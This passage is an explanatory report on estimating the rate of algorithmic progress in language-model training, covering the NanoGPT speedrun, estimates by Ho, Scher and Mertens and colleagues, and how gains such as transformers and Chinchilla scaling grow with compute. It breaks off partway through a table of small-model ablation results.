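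Gundlach argues in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) that much of the apparent gain from data comes from using it better. He cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2. Training on a newer collection of educational web pages, Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 model on one benchmark with about a tenth of the tokens that Gundlach assumes the original used. But OpenAI had probably repeated the same text many times and trained the small model for longer than was efficient. Gundlach suspects that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, gave a two- to fourfold gain.

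Repetition probably explains less of Patel and Han's result. At 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022, a budget of 10^19 operations trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Patel and Han's 2019 collection has about 9 billion tokens, enough to train this model without repeating any.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to reach a fixed level of performance in the least time. Contestants must train a language model to a loss of 3.28 or less on a sample of web text called FineWeb, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The organisers chose 3.28 to match Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms. Models in the main track can use only about 124 million parameters per token. Everyone trains on the same source of text, so the contest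 mostly measures improvements in models, training and code.

The baseline in May 2024 took 45 minutes. Contestants had cut this to about three minutes by January 2025 and to two minutes and 20 seconds by that autumn, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. In October 2026, the record fell from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. The table lists selected steps, the early ones from *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) and the later ones from Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026).

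| Change | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, new encoding of word positions | 45 min | 31.4 min |
| Muon, a new optimizer | 31.4 min | 24.9 min |
| Several changes to the architecture | 22.3 min | 15.2 min |
| Newer version of the PyTorch library (July 2025) | 178 s | 173.8 s |
| Learned values for pairs of tokens | 104.9 s | 99.3 s |
| Package including a large table of short phrases and a shallower model | 67.6 s | 39.9 s |
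| Hints from a lookup table | 39.9 s | 6.7 s |

Most of the nearly 100 records are small improvements. Between January 2025 and the 39.9-second record, a typical entry saved one or two per cent, and many saved less. Some of the savings came from other people's software, such as PyTorch, and a few from changes to how the model runs during the final test.

Gundlach analysed the first 30-fold or so of the improvement. He had the AI model Claude assign each record to a category, with spot checks, and found that architecture contributed most. He then estimated the number of operations in each run to see whether the saving came from doing less arithmetic or from doing it faster. Almost all of it came from doing less arithmetic, with faster execution contributing a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole period.

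The baseline code was already fast in 2024, so Gundlach also tried to estimate earlier gains in execution speed. Training the largest GPT-2 model cost up to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. Hardware had become about ten times cheaper per operation, and Karpathy used about a third of the operations. Those two changes would cut the cost to about $1,670, so faster execution would account for the remaining factor of a little over two. Gundlach warns that the figures for prices and the amount of training in 2019 could easily be wrong by a factor of four, so the true gain might be anywhere from negligible to large.

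The fall from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds came after his analysis and is harder to interpret. Brunborg used the machine's processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table records which token tends to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and other texts that recur on the web, a model without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while Brunborg's had 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the total gain, though, came from ordinary phrases.

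This record did cut the time needed to reach 3.28 nearly sixfold. But the table covers far more text than the model trains on, and a count of operations on the eight H100s would leave out the work of building the table. Much of the improvement also comes from looking up text instead of learning to predict it. A researcher who wants to know how much better developers have become at training models should report this record separately.

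### What the experiments imply per year

The speedrun shows how much an annual rate can depend on the dates chosen. Contestants achieved the first 30-fold gain in under two years, which is about sixfold a year. Gundlach spreads that gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives 1.6-fold a year. He uses the longer period because the baseline was a GPT-2-style model and many early entries adopted methods that other researchers had published since 2019.

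| Experiment | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 | 2013–2021 | 32 | 1.5 |
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 2012–2019 | 44 | 1.7 |
| Patel and Han, model recipes only | 2019–2025 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Patel and Han, recipes and data | 2019–2025 | about 44 | 1.9 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, as Gundlach dates it | 2019–2026 | about 30 | 1.6 |

These rates are all well below the estimates of threefold to tenfold a year for leading language models. Better data explains some of the difference. Gundlach calculates that including it would raise the speedrun's rate to about 2.2-fold a year, though he considers the data figure hard to interpret. Post-training, which none of these experiments includes, explains some more. Scale may also matter, because Gundlach and colleagues found that some gains grow with the training budget.

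The speedrun's rate is higher than Patel and Han's for model recipes, although both exclude gains from better data. Contestants tune everything for one model size and one loss, while Patel and Han used general recipes designed for much larger models. Gundlach found a similar discrepancy. His speedrun rate implies a 6.8-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, but his earlier experiments with colleagues give only a 2.85-fold gain for those years. He suspects that some speedrun methods do not work at larger scales, and that the earlier experiments missed some improvements.

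The cost of training a GPT-2-level model gives a rough check. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that it fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026, or 2.5-fold a year. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware. If hardware accounts for a factor of 11, as the prices Gundlach collected for 2019 to 2024 suggest, better methods and data account for the remaining factor of about 54, or 1.8-fold a year, which is close to Patel and Han's combined rate.

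### Where side-by-side experiments fall short

GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is more than 90 million times Patel and Han's largest budget, but some small-scale results do carry over to larger models. The Muon optimizer began in the speedrun, and Chinese developers later used it to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Gundlach also reports that the speedrun's methods help a model of 1.5 billion parameters nearly as much as one of 124 million. But a model of 1.5 billion parameters is still small, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said some of the methods are unlikely to work at scale.

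Small experiments also miss improvements that make large training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, chips can run out of memory, and moving data between them can take longer than the arithmetic. Patel and Han think that removing these obstacles was the main contribution of model research in this period. An experiment with 10^19 operations would show a gain close to 1 for such a method, because the obstacle does not arise at that scale.

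Methods also work best on the hardware and at the scale they were tuned for. An old method may do badly at a large compute budget only because nobody has adjusted its learning rate, which would make the new method look better than it is. The comparison can also understate the new method's advantage. For example, hippke ran Stockfish 8 unchanged at 1990s speeds and guessed that a version written for those machines might be a few times more efficient. Tuning both methods equally at every budget would be fairest, but it multiplies the number of training runs.

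*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that developers need constant engineering just to keep faster chips and larger clusters busy. Counting operations misses this work. A company that uses the same share of its chips' capacity as last year appears to have made no progress in this respect, even if last year's code would have left the new chips half idle. Running the old code on the new cluster and comparing times would measure the difference, but this requires access to a cluster of that size.

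These experiments also include only methods that succeeded. The speedrun's log lists the time each record saved, but not how many failed ideas came before it or how much research compute they used. Of two entries that each saved 2%, one may have taken an afternoon and the other several hundred trial runs. That difference would matter a great deal when forecasting how fast a larger research effort could find the next improvement.

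## Estimating the trade-off from models already published

Side-by-side experiments are limited to small budgets, but developers have already trained thousands of models, some of them very large, and many have public scores. A researcher who knows each model's training compute, performance and release date can estimate software progress without training new models. The drawback is that a newer model usually differs from an older one in its compute, data, methods and developer all at once.

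In its 2026 review of these estimates, Epoch AI describes two approaches. Some researchers draw a line through the models that reach a given score with the least compute. Others fit a formula that relates performance to compute and release date.

### A line through the cheapest models

1. Choose a score and list every model that reaches it.
2. Start with the first model to reach it. Moving forward in time, keep a model only if it used less training compute than every earlier one on the list.
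3. Plot the logarithm (base 10) of compute against release date for the models that remain, and fit a straight line.
4. If the line falls by m a year, the compute needed for that score falls by a factor of 10^m a year.
5. Repeat for other scores and take the median.

For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 7.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the company released 7.5 months later, took about a tenth as many and scored higher. A tenfold fall in 7.5 months is equivalent to a fall of 10^(12/7.5), or about 40-fold, in a year. The newer model also writes much longer answers, so some of the computation saved in training is used at run time instead.

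Aaron Scher used this method in a 2025 estimate that Epoch AI includes in its review. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute figures for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, then drew a trend line for the compute needed to reach every fifth point on the index. The median line showed the compute falling 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the scores with better data showed it falling about 60-fold a year.

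The rates for individual lines varied enormously. At a score of 20, eight models gave a rate of 8.6-fold a year. At 25, seven models gave 210-fold, and at 45, six models gave 30,000-fold. The line at 45 began with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less estimated compute. Anthropic was more efficient than xAI; AI training in general had not become ten times more efficient in a week.

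A commenter objected that the whole result depended on two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Many people believe the models' developers used extra compute to make up for weaker methods. A line that starts from such a model drops steeply as soon as a more efficient developer reaches the same score, even if that developer's methods have not changed. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the commenter withdrew the claim.

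The commenter is still right more broadly that catching up with Grok or Llama may be much easier than catching up with the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A single rate describes neither case well. The method also measures only catching up, which matters most to smaller developers. They can train on the output of models that have already reached a given level, an option the first developer to reach it didn't have.

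Choosing the model with the lowest compute at each date also makes it more likely that the chosen model's compute has been underestimated, because compute figures are often rough. The chance of a large underestimate grows as more models come out, which makes the line steeper. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates of about 200-fold because of a few wrong database entries, including those for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B.

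Short gaps between releases can produce absurd results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the improvement would be 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. In their own version of the method, they used ten narrow bands of capability and required at least three models on each line. They found rates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, and used these only to check their main estimate.

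Using many more models makes an estimate depend less on a few unusual ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a score that only a small share of models exceed, and tracked how this boundary moved over time. A single wrong entry has little effect on this boundary, but an error that affects most models, such as leaving out post-training compute, would still distort it.

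### A formula for compute and release date

The simplest formula treats the score as a sum of contributions from compute and time:

score = constant + k·log10(C) + s·t

Here C is training compute and t is the release date in years. A tenfold increase in compute adds k points at a fixed date, and a year of software progress adds s points at fixed compute. To use it:

1. Collect the score, compute and release date of each model.
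2. Estimate k and s together from all the models, or first estimate k from models of different sizes that share the same methods and data.
3. Work out how much less compute is needed each year to keep the score constant.

For the third step, suppose the score stays the same over a year. Better software adds s points, so using less compute must subtract s points, which means k times the change in log10(C) equals −s. So log10(C) falls by s/k, and the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^(s/k) a year.

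If s is 8 points, required compute falls 6.3-fold a year when k is 10 and 40-fold when k is 5. Halving k squares the annual factor, so a modest error in k, the value of extra compute, can change the conclusion.

In practice the problem is worse, because s depends on k. Suppose the best models gain 14.3 points a year and their training compute grows 4.3-fold a year, the rate for notable models since 2010. Growth in compute then contributes 0.63 × k points a year, and software accounts for the rest.

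| Assumed k | Points a year left for software (s) | Annual fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.2 | 170-fold |
| 10 | 8.0 | 6.3-fold |
| 15 | 4.8 | 2.1-fold |

All three rows fit the trend in the best models equally well. To choose between them, a researcher needs models that depart from the trend, such as small models released recently or several sizes of model released together. These models provide most of the information about the trade-off because larger training runs and better methods have mostly arrived at the same time.

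### The 2024 estimate from pretraining loss

Ho and colleagues used a formula of this type for pretraining loss. They gathered results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They had all the information they needed for about 231 models. The models dated from 2012 to 2023 and were scored on three standard collections of text, the Penn Treebank and two drawn from Wikipedia.

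They let the parameters N and training tokens D in the scaling law become more productive each year:

L = (A/N^α)·e^(−pt) + (B/D^β)·e^(−qt)

The constants p and q are the annual rates at which better software reduces the two parts of the loss. The productivity of each parameter then grows at a continuous rate of p/α, and that of each token at q/β. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the rates add, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every

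ln 2 / (p/α + q/β) years.

As with s/k, each term divides the effect of time by the effect of more resources. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), equivalent to a 2.7-fold fall a year (1.8 to 6.3). The ten best versions together gave a similar median but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

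The interval in the conference version of the paper is about 2 to 22 months, or roughly 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year, although the central estimate hardly changed. Readers often see only the narrower range. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of 2- to 6-fold a year.

Growth rates can also mislead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts the halving time of 8.4 months into a rate of 0.99 a year. This is a continuous growth rate, so the annual factor is e^0.99, or 2.7, rather than the 2 that 99% annual growth would give. The paper compares this rate with a 3.2-fold annual fall in the price of running open-weight models at a fixed benchmark score, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The two figures are close, but the price of running a model can fall without any change in the compute needed to train it.

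### The 2025 estimate from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to get a longer record than any single benchmark provides. They used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the paper's scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

They estimated k within families of models to separate the effect of compute from that of software. Meta trained the models in each Llama family with the same methods and data, so differences in score within a family should mostly reflect compute. They had enough data for three families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. On average, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.39 units of capability.

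They then subtracted the effect of compute from each leading model's score, leaving out models they knew to be distilled, and measured how fast the remainder grew. It grew by 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of 10^(0.297/0.39), or about six, each year.

The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on which model family is used to estimate k. The original Llama gives about 5-fold a year and Llama 2 about 4-fold, but Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold because extra compute added less capability in that family. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the difference and had no strong reason to exclude Llama 3.1. With the uncertainty within each family included, the estimates range from no progress to 50-fold a year.

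They also tried several other approaches:

- Following the models with the best software at each date, instead of the most capable models, gave 9-fold a year (3 to 40).
- Estimating k from all models, without separating them by family or date, gave 2.7- to 3.5-fold. This k is probably too high, because newer models have both more compute and better software, so some of the benefit of software counts as a benefit of compute.
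- Estimating k and s together from all models gave 20-fold (7 to 40).
- Keeping distilled models in the data gave about 5-fold.

The family-based approach deals best with the problem that compute and software rise together, but it estimates k from only twelve models by one company. The estimate from all models uses much more data but is more exposed to that problem. The error bars on any one of these results leave out the differences between the results, which are at least as important.

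### Differences between developers

The formula that Ho and colleagues used in 2024 assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given time. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) argues that this assumption can bias the result because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

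If the developers with the best methods also do the largest training runs, their models do well for both reasons, but the formula attributes the whole advantage to scale. The estimated value of scale is then too high, and the estimated rate of software progress is too low. Both errors reverse if a developer with better methods can lead the market with a modest training run while its rivals use scale to make up for weaker methods.

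Whitfill measured the bias on simulated models, using the real dates and data sizes from the 2024 study. When true progress was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between better methods and larger data sets reduced the estimate to 16.5%, while a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. He warns that these figures depend on his assumption about how much developers differ.

He also makes a rough comparison with experiments in which researchers fix the methods and vary the amount of data. The exponent β is about 0.37 in those experiments, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The continuous rate of progress is the effect of time divided by β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 would divide the rate by about nine. A rate of 0.99 a year would become 0.11, and the compute needed would fall 1.1-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold.

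That correction is probably too large. The experimental value comes from a formula that includes the irreducible loss E, which Ho and colleagues left out. If the total loss is 3.0 and E is 1.7, an exponent of 0.37 for the reducible loss looks like 0.16 for the total loss. Leaving out E shrinks the estimated effect of time in the same proportion, so the ratio of the two hardly changes. Ho and colleagues also found that including E made little difference to their halving time. The omission explains only part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.04, and Whitfill notes that the two studies could differ for many other reasons.

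A direct way to deal with the problem is to estimate each developer's efficiency. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related the log-odds of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to its compute, release period and developer.

A tenfold increase in compute added 0.789 to the log-odds. After allowing for compute and developer, the log-odds were 0.692 higher for models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) than for models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Shared software progress between the two periods therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. The midpoints of the periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this progress was equivalent to multiplying compute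 by roughly 3.5 each year.

However, an annual rate summarizes this result poorly. Models from the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, already had an advantage of 0.702, so all the measured progress had occurred by then. The estimate also changes greatly with the sample. The coefficients imply a 51-fold gain over the whole period among the larger half of the major developers' models, but only a 1.7-fold gain, statistically indistinguishable from none, among the smaller half. Improvements that work better at larger scales could contribute to the difference, but each half contains only 61 models.

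Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft's models were about 60 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient. Even within one company, after allowing for release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Developers with larger models tended to be less efficient, but this pattern was not statistically significant. If it is real, it would make estimates like the 2024 one too high.

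In the same data, differences between developers affect a line drawn through the models that used the least compute. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold. When Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers, it fell close to 8,000-fold. The 50-fold fall runs from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and about half of it, on a logarithmic scale, came from the difference between the two companies' efficiency. The compute figure for Minitron also leaves out the training of the larger model that Nvidia shrank and distilled to make it.

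### Missing compute and poorly measured post-training

Many leading developers do not publish their training compute, so researchers have to estimate it or leave their models out. Either choice can distort a trend. Scher's data, for example, left out OpenAI's o1 because there was no usable estimate of its compute. It would have been the first model in the data at Grok 3's level, and it plausibly used less compute than Grok 3. Without it, the trend line started from Grok 3 and fell more steeply than it should have.

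Outside estimates of the computation used for a model can differ by a large factor. Mertens and colleagues used a figure of about 4 × 10^27 operations for GPT-4.5, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, a model released more than a year later. They repeated their analysis without figures from the source of the GPT-4.5 estimate and found the same general pattern.

Random errors in compute tend to make estimates of software progress too high. They weaken the apparent link between compute and performance, which lowers k, so more of the improvement over time is attributed to software. Errors that affect only recent models can instead make the estimates too low. Kaplan reports that public estimates of the training compute of Anthropic's Claude models have typically been too high. Suppose researchers estimate that software progress was sixfold a year over two years, but the newest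 models used half as much compute as they thought. The total gain would then be 72-fold instead of 36-fold, or about 8.5-fold a year.

The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining. Later estimates use benchmark scores that include the benefits of post-training, but their compute figures mostly cover pretraining alone. Scher believed that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining in most of the models he studied, with Grok 4 a clear exception. He also used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort, so his estimate counts the benefits of extra run-time computation as software progress.

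Too little public data exists to estimate a separate trend for post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gave about a tenfold efficiency gain on GPQA and MATH, a set of competition problems. But that estimate covers only one improvement, on tests that suit reasoning models. Anthropic has informally suggested that post-training gives a threefold gain each year, without explaining how it reached the figure.

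### A check by hand

Comparing two models with the same training compute avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The two models used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer one scores much higher on MMLU, so the difference in score must come from something other than training compute.

To turn the difference into a rate, a researcher has to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the new score. Epoch AI estimated this from the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's earlier models that do not use long reasoning, and got a rate of 2- to 5-fold a year. The two models being compared are about 5.2 years apart, so if GPT-3's methods would have needed 100 times the compute, the rate is 100^(1/5.2), or 2.4-fold a year. If they would have needed 1,000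 times the compute, it is 3.8-fold. A tenfold error in the compute estimate changes the annual rate by a factor of only about 1.6, because the error is spread over 5.2 years.

Three weaknesses in the comparison make software progress in training look faster than it was. Because gpt-oss-20b reasons at length before it answers, it uses more run-time computation than GPT-3. OpenAI may also have trained it partly on the output of larger models. Developers have also had years to prepare their models for questions like those in MMLU. The check is better evidence for a rate of several-fold a year than for any particular number.

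### The published estimates

The table includes one more estimate from Epoch AI's review. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) fitted a statistical model and got about threefold a year.

| Estimate | Method | Annual fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Formula, pretraining loss | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%); conference version 1.5 to 64 (90%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main estimate | Formula, k from Llama families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 across families |
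| Same paper, best software at each date | Formula, k from Llama families | 9-fold | 3 to 40 across families |
| Same paper, k from all models | Formula | 2.7- to 3.5-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 and 2.6 to 4.8 (95%) |
| Same paper, k and s together | Formula | 20-fold | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| Same paper, direct comparison | Cheapest models | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 across bands |
| Scher, 2025 | Cheapest models | 16-fold (median), 60-fold (weighted) | 2 to 30,000 across scores |
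| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Formula | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Formula with developer effects | About 3.5-fold, from their 7.5-fold total | No annual interval |
| gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 | Two models with equal compute | 2- to 5-fold | One pair of models |

The confidence intervals allow for chance variation if the formula is right, while the ranges across families, bands and scores show how much the estimate changes with the researcher's choices. Neither allows for an error that all the estimates share, such as missing post-training compute. The rows also share some data and authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent studies would be.

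Scher's overall judgement was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. In Epoch AI's 2026 review, Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 2024 and 2025 papers, estimates about 10-fold a year when all training compute is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho stresses that this is a personal best guess that could easily change.

He also gives a reason to doubt the tenfold yearly rate. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so that rate implies about a million-fold gain between them, although their designs are not radically different. Better data could explain part of such a gain, as could improvements that help more in larger training runs. But all the estimates in the table use models released by 2025, before the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain describe. If better software caused much of that fall, a rate based on the older models would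 now be too low.

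## Checking whether an improvement is worth the same at every scale

The formulas in the last section assume that a new method saves the same multiple of compute in every training run. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong for their 2025 estimate, because better software could make capability rise faster with compute instead of adding the same amount at every scale. If a method saves more in larger runs, its measured gain grows as developers use more compute, even if nobody improves the method. A forecaster who wrongly attributes that growth to new discoveries will expect it to continue after training compute stops growing.

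### Scaling laws with different exponents

Suppose the reducible loss (the part above the irreducible floor) is A·C^(−α) with the old method and B·C^(−β) with the new one. The gain at a given amount of compute follows in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and the new method. Its reducible loss is B·C^(−β).
2. Find the compute C′ at which the old method does equally well, so that A·C′^(−α) = B·C^(−β).
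3. Solve for C′, which gives C′ = (A/B)^(1/α)·C^(β/α).
4. Divide by C. The gain is (A/B)^(1/α)·C^(β/α − 1).

When the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. When β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.12, for example, the gain is proportional to C^0.2, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.6. A method with a gain of 2 at 10^18 operations would then have a gain of about 50 at 10^25. Below some amount of compute, the gain is less than 1 and the old method is better.

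### From LSTMs to transformers

The largest known gain of this kind comes from replacing long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) with transformers. LSTMs, the leading language models before 2017, read a passage one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Transformers, which Google researchers introduced that year, let each token draw directly on all the earlier ones.

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that they derive from Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate. They first ran ablations, in which they replaced one part of a modern model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Each change they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of four. Efficiency rose by 87% when the normalisation step, which keeps the values inside the network in a stable range,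 came before each layer instead of after it. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed efficiency by less than 5%.

Multiplying these separate gains overstates their combined effect. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the product was 16.7, but a direct comparison gave only 6.3. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may run worse than in the original because the other parts do not suit it. For the same reason, an ablation can make a part look more important than it was.

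They then included published estimates for improvements they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. With the tested improvements, the combined factor was about 60, which left a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

Because of that gap, they compared the architectures at several scales, training transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million on web text. They also adapted the LSTM to large data sets by turning off dropout, a technique that stops a network from memorising a small data set. This change cut one model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16.

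The other changes they tested at several scales did not follow this pattern. At each scale, a modern transformer had roughly the same small advantage over a 2017-style one, and the choice between two optimizers also made about the same difference.

### From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's

The second large change is in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute (C) into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally, which is now called "Chinchilla scaling" after the model they trained. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 advice to its reliance on small models, an incomplete count of their parameters, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

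Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction instead of measuring it. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law as correct, worked out the loss of a model built on the 2020 advice, and then found how much compute a model with the better split would need to match it. Their formula gives these values:

| Training compute under the 2020 advice | Gain from Chinchilla scaling |
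|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

At 10^19 operations, both rules give roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so an experiment at that scale would show no difference between them. At 10^24, the 2020 rule gives a model with 1.2 trillion parameters trained on only 140 billion tokens. A method's gain can therefore shrink before it grows, and someone who measures it at two small budgets might conclude that the method is losing its value just before it becomes important.

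### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of notable 2025 models, which Epoch AI estimates at close to 10^23 operations. At that scale, the total gain over an LSTM was a factor of 21,400. Switching to transformers trained according to the 2020 scaling advice contributed a factor of 846, and Chinchilla scaling contributed a factor of nearly 10. All other improvements together contributed a factor of about 2.6, which includes the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models.

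They attribute 91% of the progress to the first two changes. Because gains multiply, this is a share of the logarithm of the total gain. Without those two changes, the gain would be 2.6-fold, far less than 9% of the 21,400-fold total.

In November 2026 they published a revised version with lower totals. The table compares the two versions at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for notable models in 2023.

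| Gain over an LSTM | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers trained on the 2020 advice | 725 | 352 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Improvements with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Share from the first two rows (logarithmic) | 89% | 88% |

The revision halves the total gain but hardly changes the share. The 22,000-fold figure is now about 6.5 times the total, up from about 3 times before the revision. Over the 11 years from 2012, the revised total is equivalent to a gain of about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.2-fold before. The sensitivity checks gave totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, so the evidence supports a large gain but leaves its size uncertain.

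### Measured progress with nothing new invented

The two small-scale measurements are enough for a rough calculation of how the transformer's advantage grows. Compute rose 30-fold between them and the gain rose from 6.3 to 26, so the exponent is

ln(26/6.3) / ln(30) ≈ 0.42.

Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives a gain of 26 × (10^23 / (3 × 10^16))^0.42, or roughly 14,000. This is close to the 2025 total, which is 10,700 without the allowance for mixture-of-experts models. With the exponents from the revised fits, 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, the formula above gives a gain that grows as C^0.39 and reaches about 8,000 at 10^23 operations.

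Suppose researchers stopped inventing anything after the transformer, but training compute kept growing 4.3-fold a year. The transformer's gain over an LSTM would grow about 1.8-fold (4.3^0.42) each year, so someone comparing each year's best model with an LSTM would report 1.8-fold annual software progress. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than half of a threefold annual rate and about a quarter of a tenfold one.

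Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar point by holding compute fixed. At a constant 10^18 operations, the 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 shrinks to 155-fold, and efficiency's doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13. Most of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, so progress since the switch would look much slower.

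This explanation fits some published rates better than others. Ho and colleagues' 2024 data start in 2012 and include many models from before the transformer. Later estimates rely on the leading models of 2023 to 2025, which are almost all transformers, so the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs cannot have raised those estimates. They would be too high for the same reason only if some newer improvements also became more valuable with scale.

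### The choice of baseline

The same models can show rapid progress or none, depending on the method they are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains larger mixture-of-experts transformers each year without changing its methods. The compute-equivalent gain grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at 2 relative to ordinary transformers, which use all their parameters for every token.

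Using transformers trained on the 2020 advice as the baseline would produce a third result. The table above shows that the gain from Chinchilla scaling falls between 10^16 and 10^19 operations and then rises, so a developer scaling up from 10^16 operations would appear to lose efficiency before gaining it.

Each of these rates is correct for its own baseline, but only a recent baseline helps predict how much next year's methods will improve on this year's. This is because a method's advantage over LSTMs can keep growing without giving today's developers anything new. An estimate of software progress should therefore state its baseline method and the amount of compute at which the methods are compared.

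### Sorting improvements by whether they need scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide improvements into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at small and large scales, and compute-dependent ones, which give most of their benefit only with more compute. To test this division, they trained GPT-2-style models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters using nanoGPT, a compact public training program.

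Each run lasted 50,000 steps. If a modified model reached the unmodified model's final loss in 25,000 steps, its gain was 2. If it never reached that loss, its gain was based on how long each of the two models took to reach the modified model's best loss.

| Change | Expected type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
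| Rotary encoding of word positions | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
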